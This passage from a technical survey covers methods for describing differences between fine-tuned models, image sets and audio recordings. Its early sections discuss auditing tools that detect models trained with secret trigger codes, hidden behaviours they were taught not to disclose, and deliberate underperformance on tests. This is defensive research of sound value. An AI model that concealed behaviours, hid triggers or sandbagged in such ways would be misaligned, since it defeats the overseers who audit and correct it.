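In a second failure, new adapters trained to report the secret three-digit code that activated the behaviour were right for 0 of 100 held-out models, for each of the five models tested. Guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts.

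The paper's tentative explanation is that a code is easier to recognise than to state. A website can check a password against a scrambled copy without storing the password itself, and a model may similarly store its code in a form that lets it detect the code but is hard to reverse. DIT can therefore report a hidden interest in basketball without revealing the code that brings it out, so a tester can't check the report against the model's answers in the usual way.

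The fine-tuning method also mattered. Real fine-tuning often changes all of a model's weights, without an adapter. When Goel and colleagues made hidden-topic models this way, the average score fell to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B but was still 4.58 on Gemma3-4B.

### Training on more kinds of change

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) is the most direct attempt to fix DIT's narrowness. It used fewer than 700 training models, but these covered eight categories of behaviour, including harmless quirks, harmful role-play and deliberate underperformance on tests. Most of its experiments used a Llama model with 70 billion weights, many times larger than any model Goel and colleagues used.

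They added a second stage of training to reduce invented answers. The adapter described models left out of the first stage, and a judge scored each description from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the adapter to make the higher-scoring descriptions more likely. This resembles the 2023 experiment in which Flan-T5 learned from its own best guesses, but here the judge had the right answer to compare against, because the researchers had chosen each model's behaviour.

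The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviours that their makers had trained them not to disclose. An agent investigated each model with one auditing tool and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool, which did not use the model's internals. That is a difference of about three models out of 56. The best earlier tool that did use the internals reached 44%.

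Larger models and more varied training data both improved the descriptions. On new models from familiar categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. With the larger model, training on seven categories instead of one raised the share from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, whose behaviours were unlike those in training, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then levelled off. The AuditBench figures are lower than the agent's 59% because they count single answers, whereas the agent could ask many questions and guess ten times.

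The adapter probably draws out information that the model can already almost express. Even a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small can't teach a model much, so the model itself must do most of the interpreting of the weights.

*LoRAcles*, a 2026 conference paper, fine-tunes many models on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains an explainer to answer questions about those documents from the weight changes alone. This avoids having to invent behaviours, since documents are plentiful and very varied, and the answers can be taken from their text. These explainers achieved state-of-the-art results on AuditBench. According to the documentation for one released version, *LoRAcle*, the explainer receives a compressed form of the weight diff and never runs the fine-tuned model. DIT, by contrast, has the altered model describe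 itself.

Sometimes there is no original model to compare with. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer short diagnostic questions about a network from its raw weights. After training only on harmless defects, it distinguished networks with a hidden trigger from clean ones with an AUC of 0.93. But those networks had about 2,000 weights each, and a setting that caught 94% of the altered ones also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

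### Reading activation differences with an ordinary agent

All of these explainers need a large collection of specially made models or long training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that much simpler tools can work. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position, they averaged the difference in activations:

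δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation at position *j* − original activation at position *j*).

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves what fine-tuning adds to all of them.

The researchers turned this difference into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model during an unrelated task and recorded which tokens became likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Culinary". Second, they added an amplified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model while it was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had learned to express a love of cats instead offered a coffee for cat lovers.

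A GPT-5 agent then read the activation results, gave both models up to five prompts, and wrote a description of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad objective for 91% of 33 models, while the best agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, since for a model trained on bad medical advice, naming either the subject or the bad advice was enough. Under a stricter standard, a grade of at least 4 out of 5, the rates were 30% with the activation results and 1% without them.

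The researchers treat this success partly as a warning. Every training example was about the same thing, so the models learned to keep that subject slightly active all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the signal, and the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, produced little or no signal. DIT's news models are just as narrow. Each was trained on 100 stories about a single event, so they too may be easier to interpret than most real fine-tuned models.

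### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method that needs even less access. It uses only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens, which contain information that finished answers rarely show. If fine-tuning raises a word's probability from 0.001% to 0.1%, the word becomes a hundred times more likely, but a tester would still expect to see it only once in every 1,000 samples.

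For each token *v* and each piece of text *x*, the method computes

Δ(*v*, *x*) = fine-tuned model's score for *v* after *x* − original model's score for *v* after *x*.

With the recommended settings, it takes 30 positions in each of 1,000 unrelated texts and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. It then returns the 100 tokens that appear most often across these 30,000 lists. A model trained on baking might favour "cake" slightly in every text, and counting how often the word is listed makes that visible.

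Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with activation differences on models whose fine-tuning data contained from zero to two times as much unrelated text as relevant text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens wrote better descriptions. A variant groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on baking and computer code, it produced one group for each subject and a third made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

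The method also did well on a harder case, a Llama model with 52 odd habits that its makers had trained it to conceal. The habits came from false beliefs about which answers earn high scores in training, such as the belief that recipes should include chocolate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate". Some habits showed up only when the researchers chose suitable texts. For example, a habit of using colour words in Spanish answers showed up with Spanish or multilingual texts.

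Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on the same model. Over 100 questions, the model described 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and two without it. The two methods found similar shares of the habits, but the adapter produces a sentence describing a habit, while Diff Mining produces only a word such as "chocolate". The researchers could match that word to a habit because they had the list of all 52. A tester without the list would have to guess what the model does with chocolate and then check that guess against the model's answers.

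Prompting is enough for the last step of both untrained methods, because arithmetic has already turned the models' numbers into words, but it is much less reliable on raw weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on raw weights without fine-tuning or tools. The model was good at local arithmetic, but it relied mostly on prior knowledge of public datasets to name what a network had learned to recognise. A tester who can run both models should therefore probably start with Diff Mining, and turn to a trained explainer if its tokens are too vague or only the weights are available.

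### Whether the description comes from the model

A description can be correct without revealing anything about the model's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to methods in which one language model describes another's activations. Privileged information here means what someone can learn from the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

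Earlier studies had tested such explainers on factual questions, for example by giving them activations from a text about the United States and asking for the country's currency. In their first experiment, Li and colleagues asked a language model the same questions but gave it the text instead of the activations. Llama answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as a trained explainer given the activations. Ministral did better with the text, at 68% against 61% for the explainer. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction, which matched the trained explainer on most question types. An explainer could therefore score well on these tests by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge.

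In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on facts about invented people. When a person's country fitted their name, the trained explainer got the country right 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts so that names gave no clue. With wholly invented names and facts, the explainer's accuracy was 0% on all six questions, even though the model had learned the answers. The researchers then taught the invented facts to the explainer instead of the model. The explainer gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question, while reading a model that had never learned them.

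Goel and colleagues reply that their tests avoid this problem because information about a weight diff is privileged by construction. This is convincing as far as the input is concerned, since every hidden-topic model gets the same question, which contains no clue to the topic. An explainer relying only on general knowledge could not match 94 of 100 different topics. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the adapter mainly reads the weights or the activations they produce, but in either case the topic comes from the altered model.

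The reply is weaker on the details. For a headline about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, the adapter's answer said the race drew over 10,000 spectators, a number that wasn't in the headline. The figure could have come from the training stories or from the model's general knowledge of how such reports are written, but the answer still scored 5.

For activations, the best reply is an experiment in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which trained explainers on about a million varied examples and tested them on models with secrets that were absent from the prompts. Some of the models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The explainer named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Other models had learned to assume the user's gender, a kind of change that the output comparisons in the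 previous section missed. The explainer beat the earlier internal methods there too, though the researchers already knew what the secret was about and asked for it directly.

These results show that explainers can find information that isn't in the input, but not how often an ordinary answer contains such information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists reconstruction of the surrounding text as a reason such explainers are hard to evaluate.

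Trained explainers for weight changes need a different control, which is to run them on models that lack the behaviour being tested for. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapter often reported behaviours from its training that the model it was describing didn't have. It mentioned deliberate underperformance on tests, or similar behaviour, in 33.0% of its answers about two models that did this and 15.8% of its answers about comparable models that did not. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that the model has the behaviour.

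## Comparing two sets of images

Images, like weight diffs, must be put into a form a language model can process before it can describe them. Early systems used captions or embeddings, while newer models can take in dozens of images directly. Most of these systems combine existing models without fine-tuning them for the task, and the evidence is mainly about which model should do which job.

### Choosing from a fixed list

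The simplest approach is to write all the descriptions in advance. *GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) compares sets of photos of the same kind of object, such as cats indoors and cats outdoors. It generates descriptions without using the photos, both by filling templates such as "a photo of a cat with ..." with labels from the dataset and by using GPT-2, an early language model, to complete phrases such as "a photo of a cat that is".

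CLIP does the checking. OpenAI trained CLIP on images and their captions, so that a picture and a text that belong together get similar embeddings. The system uses it in four steps:

1. It pairs each candidate with its opposite, such as "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass".
2. CLIP computes an embedding for each sentence, *t* and *t*′. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share (a photo, a cat) and leaves a direction that stands for grass.
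3. For each photo, with embedding *e*, the system computes |*e* · (*t* − *t*′)|, which measures how strongly the photo lines up with that direction.
4. A t-test compares these values between the two sets, and the candidates with the smallest p-values come first.

The researchers tested the system on 100 pairs of sets from MetaShift, a collection of photos with labels for the objects that appear together. Using only the templates, the system chose from about 66 candidate sentences per comparison. Its first choice was right 30% of the time, and one of its top five was right 63% of the time. A sentence counted as right if it named the label of either set, so a random first choice would succeed about 3% of the time. Under this rule, the test didn't check whether the system could identify which set had more of something, such as grass.

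Adding as many as 3,700 sentences from GPT-2 gave GSCLIP more descriptions to choose from with little loss in performance. Its first choice contained one of the exact labels 28% of the time, or 39% counting synonyms. But its proposer never sees the images, so it can only find differences that a person or GPT-2 would have guessed. Dunlap and colleagues also objected that GSCLIP's language was not very descriptive and that MetaShift was very noisy.

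### How VisDiff works

VisDiff, the system by Dunlap and colleagues, writes its candidates after looking at some of the images:

1. It draws 20 random images from each set.
2. BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, writes a caption for each image, about 41 characters long on average.
3. GPT-4 reads the 40 captions and lists ten things that are more likely to be true of set A than of set B.
4. The system repeats this twice with new random images, for a total of 30 candidates.
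5. CLIP scores every candidate on every image in both sets.
6. A t-test with a threshold of 0.05 removes candidates that don't separate the sets, and the system ranks the rest by AUC.

CLIP's score is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding *e*ₓ and the description's embedding *e*ᵧ:

*v*(*x*, *y*) = (*e*ₓ · *e*ᵧ) / (|*e*ₓ| |*e*ᵧ|).

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. No value marks where a description becomes true of an image, so it is hard to turn the score into a yes or no. AUC (the papers on images write AUROC) avoids this problem because it pairs each image from A with each image from B and depends only on which one scores higher. For example, suppose three images from A score 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22 for a description, and three from B score 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18. The image from A scores higher in eight of the nine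 possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

The choice of AUC for ranking made only a small difference. On the hardest comparisons, the first-answer score was 0.61 with AUC, 0.60 with the difference in average similarity, and 0.58 with the p-value.

Verifying candidates with CLIP also takes little compute. A model that answers yes-or-no questions has to process each image again for every candidate, so 30 candidates and two sets of 1,000 images would take 60,000 queries. CLIP computes 2,000 image embeddings and 30 text embeddings once, and the rest is simple arithmetic. Adding a candidate later takes only one more text embedding.

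### Three proposers and three verifiers

Dunlap and colleagues tried two alternatives to captions for the proposer. In one, they arranged the 40 images in a single grid of four rows and ten columns and showed it to a model that accepts both images and text. They used LLaVA-1.5, an open model, and GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images.

The other alternative averaged the embeddings of each set's 20 images, subtracted one average from the other, and had BLIP-2's language model turn the result into words. Minder and colleagues later used the same kind of arithmetic on the activations of fine-tuned models. The subtraction works when one set has something the other lacks. For example, subtracting "a dog" from "clipart of a dog" leaves "clipart", but subtracting "dog" from "cat" leaves a difference that is hard to express in a phrase.

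The alternatives to CLIP as the verifier were LLaVA and Vicuna, an open language model. LLaVA output yes or no for whether each image contained the thing described, and Vicuna did the same for each image's caption.

### VisDiffBench

To compare these designs, the researchers built VisDiffBench, a collection of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote pairs of phrases at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers took the top 100 Bing image results for each phrase. An easy pair contrasts dogs with cats playing in a park, a medium one contrasts SUVs with sedans on a road, and a hard one contrasts men wearing Rolex watches with men wearing Omega watches. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary photos from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with altered versions such as sketches, tattoos or scenes in snow.

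GPT-4 marked each answer as a match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). In this table, the first number in each cell is the average mark for the top-ranked answer and the second is the average for the best of the top five:

| Proposer | Verifier | Hard | Medium | Easy | ImageNet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings (BLIP-2) | CLIP | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.85 |
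| Images (LLaVA-1.5) | CLIP | 0.28 / 0.43 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| Images (GPT-4V) | CLIP | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Yes/no on captions | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.42 / 0.70 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Yes/no on images | 0.38 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.88 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | CLIP | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.96 |

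The researchers chose the design in the last row because it did best on the hard pairs and cost less than GPT-4V. Captions beat direct image input by a large margin only when the comparison was with LLaVA, although the paper says they did so consistently. GPT-4V was ahead on the ImageNet and easy pairs, level on the medium ones, and behind by 0.04 on the hard ones, or two pairs out of 50. Averaged over all 187 pairs, its first answers scored 0.78 and the caption proposer's scored 0.75. So even in 2023, a strong model could do about as well with the images as with captions.

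The results for the verifiers are clearer. With the same captions and the same proposer, the first-answer score on the hard pairs was 0.61 with CLIP, 0.38 with yes-or-no questions about images, and 0.31 with questions about captions. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its graded scores, which can show that one image fits a description slightly better than another. A caption of 41 characters also leaves out most of what a verifier might need to check.

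Using a verifier helped less than it did in the 2022 text experiments. When the proposer ranked its own suggestions for the hard pairs, the first answer scored 0.54 and the best of the first five scored 0.68. Ranking them with CLIP instead raised these scores by 0.07 and 0.12. GPT-4 was a much better proposer than the small GPT-3 model, so there were fewer errors for the verifier to correct.

Using LLaVA's captions, which were almost ten times as long as BLIP-2's, lowered the first-answer score on the hard pairs to 0.51. Performance also got worse when GPT-4 read more than 20 captions per set, perhaps because the relevant details got lost among the others. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the score on the hard pairs by only 0.01.

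Some of VisDiff's mistakes come from the captions. BLIP-2's captions of cupcakes were too general for GPT-4 to identify that one set had buttercream and the other fondant. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions themselves, as in "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption". Other mistakes come from CLIP, which is poor at judging positions, such as "a plant to the left of the couch". In a comparison of birds with aeroplanes, it ranked "images of seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight".

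VisDiffBench is also easier than most real comparisons. Three random draws of 20 images from a set of 100 cover about 49 different images, so the proposer receives roughly half of each set. With thousands of images per set, it would receive only a tiny part, and the results would depend much more on the verifier.

### How far to trust the marks

This benchmark and the next both use an LLM judge to compare each answer with the known difference. Dunlap and colleagues had four people mark 200 answers, and GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.80 with the people's average. The correlation was 0.27 for BERTScore, the similarity measure that failed to separate the systems in the 2022 text experiments. GPT-4 could still be too strict. For example, it gave half a mark to "green apples" when the known difference was "green apples in a basket" and the other set showed red apples in a basket.

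Truetsch and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge and compared its marks with a person's on more than 1,000 answers. The two gave the same mark 80.3% of the time. This figure measures exact agreement on a three-point scale, so it isn't equivalent to a correlation of 0.80. The average gap between the marks was 0.104. If every disagreement had been by half a mark, the gap would have been about 0.099 (0.197 × 0.5), so the judge and the person almost never gave opposite verdicts. The answers came from VisDiffBench, so this check doesn't show how well the judge handles driving data.

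Dunlap and colleagues also checked whether the known differences were right. They asked three people to look at each pair of sets, write down the differences they saw, and then judge the known difference. The raters accepted 96% of the known differences as correct and 93% as the best description. In 76% of cases, one of their own descriptions matched the known difference, so a system that scored much below 1 could still be doing about as well as a person.

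### AD-Diff Bench and newer models

In 2026, Truetsch and colleagues repeated the comparison of designs using current open models and pictures from self-driving cars. A street scene contains so many things that a description of the whole picture could easily miss the relevant one, so they compared objects of the same type, such as pedestrians with pedestrians. They cropped each picture to the object and some of its surroundings for context, and drew a red box around the object.

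Their benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, has 320 pairs of sets in three parts:

- **Web-scraped:** 180 pairs of 100-image sets from Bing, chosen in much the same way as those in VisDiffBench.
- **Annotation-filtered:** 60 pairs cut from three driving datasets, using labels that people had already given to the objects. The sets range from 10 to 8,000 images.
- **CLIP-filtered:** 80 pairs from the same driving datasets. For each pair, CLIP picked the 100 objects that best matched a phrase, and the researchers drew 100 others at random for comparison.

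Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts many images at once, was the proposer in every design. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, was the verifier. The researchers also tried a one-stage method, which shows Qwen 100 images from each set and asks it to propose and rank the differences in a single step. The scores are again for the first answer and the best of five:

| Method | Web-scraped | Annotation-filtered | CLIP-filtered |
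|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, images | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
| Two stages, captions | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.81 |
| Two stages, averaged embeddings | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.55 |
| One stage, images | 0.64 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.62 |

Captions no longer have an advantage over images. The first-answer scores for the two differ by at most 0.04, and neither is ahead on all three parts. Truetsch and colleagues attribute this to models that can take in separate images, whereas VisDiff had to shrink 40 of them into one grid. Using the images directly also saves the captioning step, so it is now the more sensible choice for most users. Averaged embeddings again did badly.

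Using two stages clearly helped on two of the three parts. On the annotation-filtered part, the first answers of the two image-based methods scored 0.56 and 0.53, a difference too small to be meaningful with 60 pairs. The researchers attribute this to the human labels, which make the sets clean enough that 100 images show what separates them. The other two parts contain more images that don't fit their set's description, and a verifier can average over those.

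The CLIP-filtered result may overstate the two-stage method's advantage, though. CLIP chose the images for those sets by their similarity to a phrase, and a closely related model then ranked the answers by the same kind of similarity. The web-scraped part doesn't have this problem, and the advantage there is smaller (0.73 against 0.64).

The one-stage method can be orders of magnitude faster on large datasets, so it is useful for a quick first look. A user can then check its suggestions on the rest of the images.

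Driving data was harder than web images for most methods, partly because the crops are often small, dark or blurred. Some of the labelled differences are also hard for people to see, such as the one between "parked car" and "car stopped with driver inside".

### Describing each set first

Another way to give the proposer better material is to describe each set thoroughly before comparing them. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati et al., 2025) describes one set at a time. It asks a question about ten random images, such as what colours appear in a desert landscape, and a language model condenses the answers into a claim, such as "the desert is golden yellow". WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts from general to specific, supplies competing claims and broader versions, such as "a warm colour". CLIP then tests these on the whole set. The system keeps the most specific version that holds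 for at least 80% of the images, adds it to a growing network of facts, and uses that network to choose the next question.

The researchers tested how complete these descriptions were by giving VisDiff the networks for both sets instead of its captions. On the hard pairs of VisDiffBench, the first-answer score rose from 0.61 to 0.66 and the best-of-five score from 0.80 to 0.82. On the medium pairs, the first-answer score rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and the best-of-five score from 0.86 to 0.89. The gains are consistent but small, and the largest, 0.05 on 50 pairs, amounts to two and a half pairs.

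This is some evidence against Truetsch and colleagues' view that a description of one set by itself is either trivial or endless. But it comes from sets in which nearly every image shows the relevant difference. The 80% rule would discard anything less common, so if half the cyclists in a set wore helmets, the rule would remove that fact before the comparison began.

### Chest X-rays and the case for fine-tuning

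General-purpose models work well on everyday photos, but they can fail badly on specialised ones. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tested VisDiff's design on chest X-rays. GPT-4o suggested 150 differences, such as X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs, and radiologists approved 57 of them. The researchers then added one improvement at a time. The scores give half marks for partial matches:

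| System | First answer | Best of five | Best on the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 2% | 4% | 29% |
| + captioner fine-tuned on medical data | 10% | 31% | 78% |
| + verifier fine-tuned on medical data | 29% | 58% | 78% |
| + prompts written for radiology | 30% | 62% | 84% |
| + images shown alongside the captions | 33% | 63% | 87% |
| + ten best candidates fed back to the proposer | 46% | 66% | 86% |
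| + zooming in on relevant regions | 47% | 68% | 90% |

The last column shows the effect of each medical model. With the medical captioner, the right difference was usually on the list, but general-purpose CLIP failed to identify it, and the first answer scored only 10%. Replacing CLIP with the medical verifier nearly tripled that score, while the list stayed as good as before. Fine-tuning therefore helped with both captioning and verification, and neither medical model could have compensated for the lack of the other.

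The proposer remained a general language model and needed no medical training. The largest later gain, from 33% to 46%, came from letting it see its best earlier suggestions and try again. The final step, zooming in, added the equivalent of one pair out of 57, which is too little to show that it works.

Ranking remained the weak point. When radiologists' reports replaced the captioner's output, the score for the whole list reached 97%, but the first answer scored only 38%. Feeding back the best candidates raised the first answer's score to 51%.

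Shen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, as the proposer, and didn't test the strongest general models as captioners or verifiers. Those models might close part of the gap without medical fine-tuning. For now, anyone working with specialised images should check whether the captioner and verifier can recognise the relevant features before trusting the final list.

### Purity and concentration

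In a benchmark, every image in one set may show a cat and every image in the other a dog. Differences between real sets are rarely this consistent, so researchers make benchmarks more realistic in two ways.

Dunlap and colleagues lower a pair's purity by swapping images between the two sets. A purity of 1 means no swaps, and a purity of 0 means half of each set has been swapped, so both have the same mix. If set A starts as all cats and set B as all dogs, a purity of 0.4 makes A 70% cats and 30% dogs, and B the reverse. "Shows a cat" then has a validity of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4. In general, the purity equals the validity of a perfect description.

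Truetsch and colleagues also lower a pair's concentration by adding images from a third set to both sides. If a set has *n* original images and the researchers add *m* others, the concentration is

*c* = *n*/(*n* + *m*).

At a concentration of 0.4, 40% of the images in set A and none in set B show what is special about A. The validity is again 0.4.

Although the two measures match in this way, low values make the task hard for different reasons. At a purity of 0.05, about 52% of the images in A and 48% of those in B show cats, so the proposer will see plenty of cats but can hardly detect that A has more. At a concentration of 0.05, only one in 20 images from A shows a cat. A random draw of 20 contains no cats 36% of the time, in which case the proposer may never see the difference.

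VisDiff still works fairly well with moderate swapping. On the hard pairs, its first-answer score fell from 63% at full purity to 49% at a purity of 0.4. Truetsch and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models on 39 of their annotation-filtered pairs. Accuracy dropped steeply only after purity or concentration fell to about 0.5. None of their methods was reliable at very low concentrations, and the one-stage method's accuracy fell fastest because it had no verifier to check the full sets for weak patterns.

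#### Right answers to a question with no answer

In the other test, the one-stage method oddly still gave the original difference in 35% of cases at a purity of 0, while the two-stage methods fell to around zero.

Suppose A originally contained cyclists with helmets and B cyclists without. After shuffling, half of the cyclists in each set wear helmets. Qwen processes 100 images from each set, distinguishes the two kinds of cyclist, and reports that helmets are more common in A. The judge compares this report with the original label and marks it correct, even though it is false for the shuffled sets.

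A verifier catches this error because the description "cyclists with helmets" fits the images in A and B equally well on average. Its AUC is therefore close to 0.5, and it does not rank high. VisDiff also removes most such candidates with its t-test.

The true rate of false findings was probably higher than 35%, because the benchmark counts only answers that match the original label, and any other difference the method reported between identical sets would also have been false. Truetsch and colleagues conclude that concentration better tests how a method will do in practice, because a model can't score well on it just by recognizing two kinds of image.

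### Differences too rare to see

A tool for comparing driving datasets needs to detect even very rare differences, because some of the rarest matter most for self-driving cars. Truetsch and colleagues give the example of ambulances in the driving dataset nuImages, which make up only 42 of the 784,444 objects labelled as vehicles, a concentration of about 0.00005.

Imagine comparing this dataset with a similar one that has no ambulances. The proposer draws 20 vehicles from each side in each of three rounds, so it sees 60 from the side with the ambulances. The chance that at least one is an ambulance is

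1 − (1 − 42/784,444)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. It would need to see about 13,000 vehicles to have an even chance of finding one. Even then, it would have to treat a single picture among thousands as worth mentioning.

Suppose someone adds "ambulances" to the list of candidates by hand. The formula from the first section gives a perfect description with a validity of 0.00005 an AUC of about 0.50003. Almost any other candidate would rank above it, including some that score higher only by chance.

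A significance test could help if the verifier gave reliable yes-or-no answers, because 42 ambulances on one side and none on the other is very unlikely to happen by chance. But the verifier would have to be extremely accurate, since mistaking one vehicle in 1,000 for an ambulance would add nearly 800 false ones to each side. CLIP's average similarity wouldn't help, because ambulances would have to score about 60 standard deviations above other vehicles to shift the average noticeably.

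When differences are moderately rare, a better choice of images helps. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier on CLIP embeddings to predict which set each image came from. It then captions only the ten images most typical of each set, and a language model, GPT-5-mini, describes the difference. Training the classifier usually takes less than 15 seconds, and as few as three to five images per set are enough. Zhong and colleagues (2022) used a similar method for texts, showing GPT-3 those that RoBERTa had classified most confidently.

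The system can also find differences without captions. It runs a sparse autoencoder on the images' embeddings and finds the features whose activity differs most between the two sets. It names each feature with the closest matches from a list of 20,000 common English words.

Both were tested on Noisy-Diff, a benchmark in which most images in both sets show the same thing. For example, both sets might contain ordinary pictures of dogs, but one also has some dogs on surfboards and the other some dogs with motorcycles. The pictures that differ make up about 5% to 50% of a set. The score is the similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the known label ("surfboard").

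Across 90 comparisons, VisDiff's average score was 0.30, and it tended to do worse as the difference became rarer. Choosing the images with the classifier raised the score to 0.47, the autoencoder reached 0.55, and a mix of candidates from both reached 0.68. Neither new method did noticeably worse on rare differences. The autoencoder method took about one hour for all the comparisons, and VisDiff took more than five.

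Flora and colleagues also gave GSCLIP the list of 20,000 words, and it scored 0.47, well above VisDiff. A fixed list is a disadvantage when the difference is hard to name in advance, but it helps when the difference is rare, because the system tests "surfboard" on every image even if no surfboard appears in a sample.

These scores probably favour methods that answer with single words, because the labels are single words. They are also hard to interpret. When the label was "horse", the autoencoder's answer "pasture" scored 0.58, which seems fair for a useful clue but is higher than the method's average. By a stricter measure, the autoencoder's first answer matched the label exactly 8% of the time, and one of its top five answers did 24% of the time. For GSCLIP, the figures were 3% and 12%.

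The autoencoder method also works on very large sets. The researchers split ImageNet's million-plus training images into two halves and removed a different category from each. Computing the CLIP embeddings took about ten hours, and each comparison then took a few minutes. The average score was 0.41, with answers such as "builder" for buildings and "armor" for protective coverings. Even the smallest missing category made up about 1% of the images, nearly 200 times the share of ambulances among the vehicles in nuImages.

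## Comparing audio recordings

Most research on describing differences in sound compares two recordings, not two sets of recordings. It still depends on fine-tuning, whereas prompting a general-purpose model is now usually enough to compare texts or everyday photos.

Researchers compare recordings directly because separate captions can miss the difference. For two recordings of heavy rain, one caption might describe a non-stop downpour and the other heavy, steady rain. Both captions are accurate, but a reader can't tell from them which rain is louder. Takeuchi, Ohishi and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Audio Difference Captioning Utilizing Similarity-Discrepancy Disentanglement* to introduce audio difference captioning, in which a model receives both recordings and describes how they differ. Its answer might be "Make the rain louder", an instruction for turning the first recording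 into the second.

### Separating what two recordings share

To get pairs with small, known differences, the researchers mixed their own ten-second recordings. Each had rain or passing cars in the background and up to two other sounds, such as a dog, thunder or church bells. The second recording in a pair might have a louder background, a quieter dog or an extra sound. The researchers then asked five people to write the differences as instructions, because ordinary sentences tended to be like "First sound is louder than second sound", which doesn't name the sound. The collection, AudioDiffCaps, has 5,996 pairs for development and 1,720 for testing.

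The system computes embeddings for successive moments of both recordings, and a second network compares them. This second network can only relate moments in one recording to moments in the other.

They also split each recording's representation into two halves, one for what the recordings share and one for what differs. Nobody labelled which sounds belonged in which half. Instead, the researchers added two terms to the training loss:

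*L* = *L*_words + λ(*L*_shared + *L*_different).

*L*_words penalises wrong words in the description. *L*_shared falls as the shared halves of a pair become more alike, and *L*_different falls as the other halves become less alike. The number λ sets how much the separation counts.

The paper's main measure is SPIDEr, the average of two scores, CIDEr and SPICE, that compare an answer with reference descriptions. CIDEr counts matching words and phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. SPICE breaks each text into objects, properties and relations and measures how many match. Neither score uses the recordings, so an answer of "make the rain quieter" would still earn some credit when the reference is "make the rain louder". CIDEr has a much wider range than SPICE, so it usually determines the result.

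The SPIDEr score, multiplied by 100, was 51.1 for an ordinary network and 54.9 for one that could only compare across recordings. Separating the shared content before the comparison raised the score to between 55.6 and 55.8, and separating it afterwards raised the score to between 58.7 and 59.9. It makes sense that separating afterwards worked better, because rain counts as shared only if the other recording has it too.

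Komatsu, Fujita and colleagues (2023), in *Audio Difference Learning for Audio Captioning*, avoided the need for difference descriptions altogether. They took a recording *x* with a human caption, mixed in another sound *r*, and trained the system so that subtracting the second sound's features would leave those of the original:

features(*x* + *r*) − features(*r*) ≈ features(*x*).

The caption of *x* is then the correct description of the difference. For example, if *x* is children playing and *r* is a car horn, subtracting the horn from the mixture should produce the caption about children.

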